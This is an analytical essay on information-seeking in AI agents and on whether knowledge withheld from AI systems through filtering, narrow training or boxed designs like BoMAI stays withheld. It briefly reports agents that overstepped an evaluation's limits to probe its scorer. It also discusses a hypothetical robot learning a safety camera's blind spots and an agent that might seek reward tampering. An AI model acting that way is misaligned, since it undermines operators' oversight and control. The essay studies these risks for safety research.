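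This method can only choose among models the agent already has. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that also adds new ones. It keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by how well they explain the data, and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best model still predicts badly, the system prompts a language model for new candidates, fits them to the data and drops the weakest.

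In one test, the system had to discover the law that determines the speed of a simulated chemical reaction. It could vary seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity, and had 25 experiments, three of which it didn't choose. It began with nine standard laws and up to 12 suggested by the language model. In one run, the best law fitted the data badly after the 6th and 15th experiments, so each time the system asked the language model for new laws. One law from the second batch sharply reduced the system's error.

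Overall, the Model Discovery Agent needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than a rival that combined a language model with an automated search for formulas. But Murphy's examples of laws found after 15 experiments show mixed results. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass. For a reaction that involved both an inhibitor and temperature, the agent passed with an error of 0.033 and its rival failed with 0.750, although the agent's law contained three factors that don't belong in it. For another reaction, the agent failed with 0.115 while its rival passed with 0.018.

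A second test used 30 simulated diabetes patients, each with 13 hidden variables. The system observed two episodes, then chose four more from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. In one case it added hidden variables for the lingering effect of insulin and the delay in the glucose sensor. The robot needs the same kind of repair for its humidity problem.

It predicted glucose better than the four alternatives. Three of these used data from the experiments it had chosen, so its advantage over those three must have come from how it used the data. Murphy reports some evidence from the chemistry tests that the experiments it chose were also better than random ones.

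So a missing variable isn't always a permanent obstacle. But Murphy programmed the check that triggers the search for new models, and the language model was presumably trained on a lot of text about chemistry and diabetes. The experiments don't show how well the system would do if nobody had described the missing mechanism.

### Agents that explore only because it pays

In nearly all these experiments, the designers either rewarded curiosity or programmed the agent to look for informative data. The results show how well agents can fill gaps in their world models when they try, and which gaps remain. They are weak evidence about whether an agent with some other goal would try to fill those gaps, since the car and the maze agents usually had no other task competing for their time.

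In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only on task reward. In one task, an agent chose among three slot machines with unknown odds. In another, it had to reach a goal on an icy grid with holes. Each environment stayed the same for a random number of episodes before being replaced, so early discoveries could be useful later. The paper scales scores so that 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the environment.

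| Average number of episodes in the same environment | Slot machines | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With 30 episodes, the agent also beat Thompson sampling at the slot machines, 0.70 to 0.61. Cutting the agent's memory on the grid to a quarter lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.12. The agent visited many parts of the grid early on, but increasingly kept to the paths that led to the nearest goal.

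These results suggest that an agent can learn to explore because exploring earns more reward. But the scores measure exploration only indirectly. If the environment changes after almost every episode, no agent can benefit much from what it learns, so a score near zero doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring. The training data also came from random actions, so the agent did not have to discover by itself that trying things is useful.

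Agents did not always need foresight to explore. An agent trained to ignore all later episodes did about as well at the slot machines, though it scored 0.41 instead of 0.67 on the grid. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this exploration to an accidental form of Thompson sampling, in which the agent's choices vary while it has little experience and become more consistent as it gains more. Some exploration may therefore be a side effect of how a system learns, without the system calculating that the information is worth having.

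Training can also fail to produce worthwhile exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. An agent can't tell that information is useful until it knows how to use it, and it can't learn to use it until it has explored enough to find it.

The two kinds of exploration stop at different points. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 points a day from the ramp, and could gain 0.1 bits a day by cataloguing the paint colours of the shelves. With β = 10, cataloguing earns it 1 point a day, so it stops making deliveries until the gain falls below 0.05 bits a day. With β = 0, it never starts cataloguing. A robot that explores only to improve its deliveries leaves gaps in its model wherever they don't affect deliveries, while a curious robot may keep exploring until it has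 learned everything its model can express.

Curiosity therefore weakens any safeguard that relies on the robot having no use for a fact. Even if its operators don't want it to learn that the safety camera in aisle 3 is off at night, a large β gives the robot a reason to study the camera, because the camera follows a pattern the robot can learn. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by first identifying which information the task requires and then rewarding the agent only for finding that information. Their agent did substantially better than earlier ones on difficult navigation tasks. A robot trained this way would have no reason to study the camera unless the camera affected its deliveries.

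## Experiments and observations on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, and adds the result to the prompt for the next action. The model's training text gives it a lot of general knowledge but may include little about the particular house, website or game the agent is working in. Developers usually train these agents to succeed at tasks, without a separate reward for curiosity. Researchers have tested whether the agents explore enough, whether they stop at the right time, and whether training changes either.

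Nearly all of this evidence is about agents' ability to seek information. An agent may search because a researcher told it to, or because it can't do its task otherwise, so only a search that neither the instructions nor the task called for would be good evidence of a wider motive to learn.

### Early tests with slot machines

The early tests used bandit problems, like the robot's choice between the ramp and the lift. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, described such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and put the history of choices and payoffs in the prompt. The models' weights stayed fixed, so a model could learn about the options only by reading that history. The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary instead of the raw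 history.

This suggests that part of the problem was keeping track of past results. A line such as "option B gave a reward on 3 of 7 tries" saves the model from tallying results from a long list and shows which options it has barely tried.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) found that models tended to settle early on the best option they had tried so far. They also often worked out a sensible choice and then made a different one. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, led them to explore more.

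*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that language models used evidence well on small problems but less well on moderately large ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better than other models of the same size from the same company, but they tended to be slow or expensive. Language models were also useful when there were too many possible actions to try them all. The model suggested a short list of candidates for a standard bandit algorithm to test, and this worked far better than a method without a language model.

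### How much agents discover when told to explore

Newer studies use environments that more closely resemble physical places. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put agents in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The researchers gave the agents no task except to gather as much useful information as they could in at most 100 steps, and counted how many checkpoints each one reached. A checkpoint is a fact that a good explorer should discover, such as the location of a room or what an object can do.

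The researchers then tested whether the discoveries were useful. A second agent, which always ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks in the same worlds with and without notes from the exploration.

| Exploring model | Average share of checkpoints found | Change in the second agent's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
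| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |

How well language-model agents explore therefore depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything on the list, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The weaker models often stopped early or repeated themselves. Extra steps alone wouldn't have fixed this, because Llama and Claude both used about 98 steps on average in the laboratory, but Llama found 34% of the checkpoints and Claude found 89%.

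The negative numbers in the last column are small, and some may be due to chance. But they fit an exception to Good's theorem, which covers only agents that use information correctly. The second agent was given the notes without having to work for them and still did slightly worse with them, probably because incomplete or repetitive notes distracted it.

### What training does to exploration

Ye and colleagues also measured what happens when developers train an agent only on tasks. They used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score of

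(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. When task success was the only reward, training raised the average success rate from 25% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 74% for Qwen3-4B. But when the models were asked to explore without a task, the share of checkpoints they found fell after training, from 22% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 19% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 7 to 12 steps, down from 37 to 63 before training.

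Agents in the experiments by Rentschler and Roberts did learn to explore from task reward alone, but they stayed in the same environment for many episodes, so early discoveries helped them later. Ye and colleagues rewarded each task separately, and an agent that has to put a mug in a cupboard gains little by mapping the rest of the house. Another explanation for their result is that the models had practised only with tasks, so they may have become worse at following an instruction that didn't contain one.

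The researchers then mixed in some training that rewarded the share of checkpoints found, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts.

| Model and training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

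The gains are consistent but modest, and the comparison doesn't count the extra steps given to agents that explored first. In a version of the household with moved objects, changed rules and added distractions, agents trained only on tasks lost much more of their success than agents also trained on exploration.

Training on exploration also changed what agents did when nobody asked them to explore. Among ordinary tasks that the agents failed, the rate of information-seeking was 1.0% with task training alone and 7.5% with the mixture. The agents also became much less likely to repeat an action that had just failed, and they recovered from 20% of errors instead of none. So a habit that developers reward in one setting can spread to another. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing unprompted information-seeking, but the agents were still seeking information as part of a task,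 and their developers had rewarded them for doing so.

### Checking beliefs that may be out of date

An agent that explores thoroughly at the start can still end up with a wrong world model if the world changes while it works. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) studied this with GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds. One had objects that moved and locks that opened and closed, another had tools that depended on each other, and the third had routes that could become blocked. The agent kept a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool was available. It could use a step either to check one belief, which always revealed the truth, or to work on its task.

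Song and Cai's method, EnvProbe, gives each belief a priority by adding up four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how important the belief is to the task
- how closely it bears on the next planned action
- how long ago the agent last checked it
- how uncertain the agent says it is

The agent checks the belief with the highest total if that total is above a threshold and the agent has checks left. In the world of tools, 43.1% of its beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In the other two worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Choosing what to check therefore mattered, although most of the agent's beliefs were still wrong.

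Including the agent's own uncertainty estimate in the total made its beliefs less accurate. When the researchers removed it, accuracy in the world of tools rose to 48.8%. When they instead removed the importance of the belief, accuracy fell to 27.1%. An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss every mistake it is confident about.

But more accurate beliefs did not mean more success. Without the uncertainty number, the agent completed 8.2% of its tasks instead of 20.5%. Song and Cai explain this as a trade-off between checking and acting. Suppose a task needs at least K effective actions and the agent has H steps. If each action it takes is effective with probability at most η, then

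probability of success ≤ η × (H − average number of checks) / K

With H = 30, K = 20 and η = 0.8, an agent that makes 15 checks succeeds at most 60% of the time, however accurate its beliefs are. With five checks, the formula's upper limit is 100%.

The evidence that checking helps is weaker than the paper suggests. Song and Cai say that EnvProbe substantially improves accuracy over agents that never check, but their main results compare it with checking at regular intervals. They report only one figure for an agent that never checked, 38.7% in the two worlds without tools, which is higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking did harm, but it certainly isn't evidence that it helped. The researchers also supplied the list of beliefs and the importance of each, so the experiment tests how well an agent chooses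 among possible checks, not whether it would think of them.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also gather too much information. In theory it should stop when another observation isn't worth the resources it takes, but to apply that rule it has to estimate how useful an observation will be before making it.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to make this judgement in simulated medical interviews. One model asked a patient up to 20 questions. After each answer, a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, decided whether to stop the questions. Once it stopped them, a third model made a diagnosis from the conversation. In the three conversations the researchers examined closely, Qwen2.5-3B was consistently unlikely to stop before it was trained, however much the patient had already revealed.

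Ordinary training on examples of good and bad stopping points made the model more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the conversation contained. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues built pairs of conversations that had the same length and differed only in the last question and answer. In one, the last answer raised the rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the model should stop. In the other, a less useful question left that rate below 30%, so the model should continue. The researchers also trained the model to write out a reason for each decision.

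After this training, the model's stopping points led to more correct diagnoses than a fixed stopping rule with the same average number of questions. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did no better or only slightly better than the fixed rule. On skin conditions, which the training data didn't focus on, the model with the new training kept a smaller advantage, while the other two did worse than the fixed rule.

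The evidence for the written reasons is mixed. On 102 conversations, the original model correctly judged whether there was enough information 57% of the time. Training on the pairs raised this to 85%, but adding the written reasons lowered it to 66%. The researchers found signs that the reasons helped the model learn something more general, though one test used only about 31 conversations. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking, the model trained with the full method solved more problems and wrote less.

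*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed to stop searching. The agent had to choose one of 14 options and pay for each one it inspected. Its score was the value of the option it chose minus its total inspection costs. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found the option it would eventually choose, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections. It then inspected all the others "to ensure I'm not missing a better option", paid 134 in total, and scored −40.71. Once trained with reinforcement learning, the model stopped after eight inspections that cost 27 in total, chose the same option and scored 66.29.

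The six inspections that the trained model skipped would have cost 107. Making all six would have been worthwhile only if they had revealed an option worth more than 200, over twice the value of the best one found by then.

Shen and colleagues present this case as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often such failures happen. Across 100 problems of this kind, training raised the average score only from 0.310 to 0.376. An agent scores 0 if it inspects everything and 1 if it goes straight to the best option, which no agent could do reliably without knowing the values in advance. Training raised the score much more, from 0.350 to 0.767, in a related game where the agent sees options one at a time and can't go back. The model had not trained on either kind of problem. But the researchers did only one training run and one evaluation, so a second attempt might give rather different results.

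In another case, the same base model made the opposite mistake. It wrote that it needed to inspect the items, then committed itself after looking at only four of the eight. It was therefore bad at judging what information was worth, rather than generally inclined to seek or avoid it.

### How much of the problem is missing information

Shen and colleagues also separated the difficulty of finding information from the difficulty of acting. They presented five kinds of planning problem in three ways. In a stock-control problem, for example, the model either received the entire problem in writing and gave an answer, ran the shop period by period given the demand figures, or ran the shop but had to look up the demand for each product itself. The scores below are averages over the five kinds of problem, on a scale from 0 for a simple default plan to 1 for the best possible plan.

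| What the model had to do | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem on paper | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Act step by step, with all the figures | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Act step by step and find out the figures | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, having to find the figures lowered the agent's score by only 0.027, whereas having to act step by step lowered it by 0.731. Most of its failures therefore came from being unable to carry out a plan over several periods, not from missing information. It could work out a solution, but when acting it made mistakes such as spending most of its budget early.

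However, information has little value to an agent that can't use it. After training taught the model to act competently, having to find the figures lowered its score by 0.060, more than twice the drop before training. As an agent's other skills improve, missing information may become a larger share of what holds it back, which gives a capable agent more reason to look for that information.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

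The clearest sign of change comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players must work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the games.

The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at release, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model because ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations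 so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still much higher than Sol's score.

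The difference between the harnesses also suggests why agents fail. With the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5% at the low one, but with the Provider Adapter it stayed above 96% at every setting, including no extra reasoning. The games were the same, so Astra probably lost most of those points because it couldn't keep track of what it had already worked out, not because it tended to explore too little. This resembles the earlier finding that GPT-4 explored well only with a summary of its results. Sol also did much better with similar settings. The Decoder reports that it scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own tests, which did not use the official harness.

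Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought AI systems might need far more exploration to solve the same games. An agent that learns more from each observation needs fewer observations, so a small number of exploratory actions doesn't by itself show that an agent explored too little.

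In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own programs. In one game, it began with a program for navigating a maze. It later added rules for combat and a model of moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. The robot with no variable for humidity would need to extend its model in a similar way.

This is much easier in a game than in a warehouse. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and no randomness, so a single failed prediction proves that the model is wrong, whereas the robot can always attribute a wobbling shelf to chance. The games also have definite goals and use only basic concepts that people already share. A player who starts a game without instructions can guess that there are hidden rules to find. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

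### What agents look for without being asked

The best agents can therefore explore well when someone tells them to or when a task plainly requires it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether they would be motivated to look for information that nobody asked for. Even a player that wants only to win has to learn the rules in ARC-AGI-3, and asking questions was the only way to reach a diagnosis in the medical interviews.

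Some evidence comes from outside controlled experiments. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a group of OpenAI agents that overstepped the limits of an evaluation in July. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is worrying, but it can't establish that such agents have a general drive to learn.

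An agent that cared only about its score would want to know how the scorer worked, and so would an agent that wanted to understand everything around it. Observing an agent investigate its scorer therefore does little to tell us which motive it has.

The number of agents doesn't add much evidence either. Agents that run on similar models in the same evaluation are likely to share tendencies and may influence one another, so their choices are closer to one observation than to many. People also investigated this incident because something had gone wrong, so to estimate how common the behaviour is, we would need to know how many agents had a similar opportunity and ignored it. Investigators have to infer motives largely from what agents do and write, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour.

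Researchers could run a better, controlled experiment by giving agents an ordinary task and leaving two facts within reach, one useful for the task and one useless. Both facts would be equally easy to discover, and the instructions would mention neither. An agent that investigated only the useful fact would be seeking information only for its use in the task, while one that regularly investigated both would have a broader tendency to explore. Running the test before and after exploration training would show whether the habit that Ye and colleagues observed extends to facts irrelevant to the task.

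## Whether knowledge withheld from an AI system stays withheld

The operators of the warehouse robot could try in advance to keep it from investigating the safety camera in aisle 3. They could remove every mention of the camera from the robot's training data, confine the robot to work where cameras don't matter, or arrange its rewards so that knowing about the camera would never help. Researchers have proposed similar measures for more powerful AI systems and tested some of them.

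### Narrow experts and systems without models of people

A system that knew a lot about proteins but nothing about computer security or psychology would struggle to break into a server or mislead its operators. Bengio and colleagues discuss this kind of narrow expertise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), although their main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without goals of its own.

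A narrow expert is useful only for tasks that don't need the fields it lacks, and fields overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether developers can remove harmful capabilities, such as offensive hacking, that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, such as defensive cybersecurity. A system that finds security weaknesses to repair them already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

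Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) considers leaving out something more specific, namely any model of human beings. A system that can't predict people is less able to manipulate them. Human approval is also a more independent check on its work, because a system with no model of what people approve of can't aim at approval directly. But many useful tasks involve people, and a system may come to model people implicitly from what they make and do. A robot trained only on pallet records could learn that the aisles are blocked more often just before noon. It would then have a variable that tracks the staff's lunch break, even though nobody had told it about staff.

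### What filtering removes

Developers can also train a language model on broad data with only the documents about a dangerous topic removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted the models to lack certain specialised knowledge of biology. To measure that knowledge, they used a public set of questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves.

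The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage more closely, and removed only 5% of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the withheld topic, they did no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can often guess those without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, where random guessing scores about 25%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other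 models could answer from the choices alone.

The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original set, so it may not have had much of this knowledge. The experiment shows that filtering can prevent a modest amount of learning in a fairly small model, but it is weaker evidence about what filtering would do to a model that would otherwise become an expert.

The researchers then trained the models further on text about the withheld topic. The filtered models resisted recovering the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. When the further training used unrelated encyclopedia text, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. Keeping knowledge out of a model's training seems to have a more lasting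 effect than teaching the model to suppress it.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much text in absolute terms, and is about 1/1,800 of the original training text. They think the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge may be getting good enough material. The question set's developers reported that their datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though these cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the real subject.

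### What returns when somebody supplies the information

Filtering had much less effect when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts because they could still read and use facts they had not learned.

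Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. Models with both defences did better across the tests than models with either one, but no combination of defences withstood every test.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through online search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable if the model only repeats what it finds, but less convincing if it can combine fifty documents, notice which ones conflict and explain the result to a beginner. The reply also applies only to misuse by people. If the worry is what the robot itself will do, it doesn't matter that its operators could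 also have looked up the camera's schedule.

### Finer filters and larger models

Even a careful filter for whole documents can miss scattered fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents with occasional French quotations. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tested this on medicine, aiming for models that knew little about it but still knew related biology.

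The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Their free-form answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models.

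The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The factor of 7,000 also seems to depend on extrapolation. Training compute varied by a factor of a few hundred across the models, so an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any the researchers describe. A much larger model might also make better use of the fragments that every filter misses.

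*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another approach, which steers unwanted knowledge into particular parts of the network during training so that developers can remove it afterwards. The researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. For the same loss of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter did.

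The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing anything precise. If they are right, developers can use filtering to withhold facts from a system but not to remove a motive for seeking them.

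### Inferring what nobody stated

A system may also work out a missing fact from the documents that remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and an unknown one with a label such as "City 50337". One of the unknown cities was Paris. No document contained its name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away.

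An exact distance to one known city places the unknown city on a circle. A second distance leaves at most two possible locations, and a third usually shows which is correct. The model had to combine evidence like this from about 5,000 training examples for each unknown city. When asked directly which city the label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer to pick a food eaten in the city, giving the right option an average probability of 57% when the others came from neighbouring countries.

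The model did this without the training documents in its prompt. A person who checked each document would have found no statement of the secret, and the model wrote out no reasoning that could have been monitored.

In another task, the models were trained on individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities a model gave showed which coin it had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on.

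However, the models were unreliable, especially on complicated patterns. The researchers also made the inference easier by training on a dataset with little irrelevant material and, in most tasks, labeling each unknown. They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. Those models are now old, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data in practice.

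Later studies found that models also draw broad conclusions about how to behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and then called themselves risky, without being trained to describe themselves that way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. A filter that looks for dangerous statements would probably pass a list of old bird names, because each name is harmless.

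Adding false documents to training data may not hide a true fact, because models can learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that they absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong documents into their training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the withheld topic, perhaps because the models became more familiar with its vocabulary.

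Many weak clues can together make a withheld fact seem probable. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the camera being off at night. It then finds 20 independent clues, such as electricity bills and maintenance times, each 1.5 times as likely if the camera is off as if it is on. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the probability to 77%. If the operators remove half the clues, the probability rises only to about 5%. Removing indirect evidence can therefore work well, but the operators have to recognise the clues, and a better reasoner will find clues they missed.

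### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a design for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that should come to treat the outside world as useless for getting reward. Like AIXI, BoMAI considers a vast range of possible environments and is impossible to build in practice.

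BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It acts in episodes, and in each one it tries to maximise only that episode's reward. If the operator moves to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. To explore, BoMAI hands the episode over to a human mentor, as Mentee does.

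Suppose BoMAI finds a message that would persuade the operator to do something outside the room. By the time the operator can act on it, the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward BoMAI is designed to maximize.

But BoMAI has to learn this, and its experience fits more than one model. In model A, the reward is the number the operator types. In model B, it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside might change later. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so no amount of ordinary experience favours A over B. If BoMAI believed B, it might try to get somebody to tamper with the computer.

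Cohen and colleagues address this through BoMAI's prior. Each world model has limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Model A can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and update it afterwards. Model B must compute what will happen outside before it can predict the current episode's rewards, so it should need more memory during the episode. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each extra unit of that memory. If B needs 20 more units than A and β is 0.5, B's weight falls by a factor of about a million. BoMAI always plans with its most probable model, so A only has to be more probable than B.

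The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that a model needs more memory than the true model if it is accurate enough about what BoMAI experiences but is one in which this episode's actions affect this episode's reward through the outside world. Under this assumption, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI plans only with models that have no such link.

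The assumption could be false, because a model might save memory by simplifying some details of the room, then use only part of the saved memory for a crude link to the outside. The researchers looked for evidence in successful agents for ten simulated control tasks, using the width of each agent's neural network as a rough measure of memory. A task described by 2 numbers needed a network 20 units wide, while two tasks described by 24 numbers needed widths of 400 and 1,600. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It suggests that larger environments usually take more memory to model, but the proof requires a stronger claim.

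The theorem also applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. They acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not those answers are correct.

BoMAI differs from the other proposals because the belief that keeps it safe is meant to be true. In an earlier version of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists. They argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if omniscient. More knowledge would only confirm that it has nothing to gain outside the room, provided that the room really is sealed and its rewards stop when the episode ends.

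### Which barriers are likely to last

Each proposal blocks at least one of the four conditions for deliberately closing a gap (relevance, conceivability, access and cost).

| Proposal | Condition it mainly blocks | What could restore the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow expertise | Access, and relevance while the tasks stay narrow | Wider tasks, or documents and tools from other fields |
| No models of people | Access, and perhaps conceivability | Traces of people in ordinary data |
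| Filtered training data | Access and cost | Information in the prompt, search tools, or inference from what remains |
| BoMAI | Relevance | Rewards that continue after the episode, or a room that is not sealed |

Increasing the resources needed to acquire knowledge is probably the least durable way to withhold it. Suppose a safeguard multiplies the resources needed to learn something by F, and that requirement then halves every T years. After T × log₂F years, it is back to its original level. If T is one year, a factor of 10 lasts 3.3 years and a factor of 1,000 lasts about ten. The barrier fails sooner against agents with longer time horizons, because they will spend more resources to learn the same fact.

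How long a fact can be withheld from an AI system depends on the fact. A system with a search tool can find anything published. An unpublished fact that leaves traces, such as the camera's schedule, becomes harder to withhold as systems get better at inference. A random six-digit door code can't be inferred this way, because nothing else in the warehouse depends on it. If the lock allows three attempts, a robot that has to guess will succeed three times in a million, however intelligent it is. Operators can therefore expect a random code to stay secret much longer than a fact with visible effects, as long as the robot never sees anyone use the code.

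Barriers to conceiving of something are hard to maintain in a system with broad training. A single document may supply the missing concept, and a system that notices its own prediction errors can ask another system for ideas, as Murphy's Model Discovery Agent did. They are awkward to check as well, because a question about hidden cameras introduces the idea of hidden cameras. (The operators could test a copy of the robot and then delete it.)

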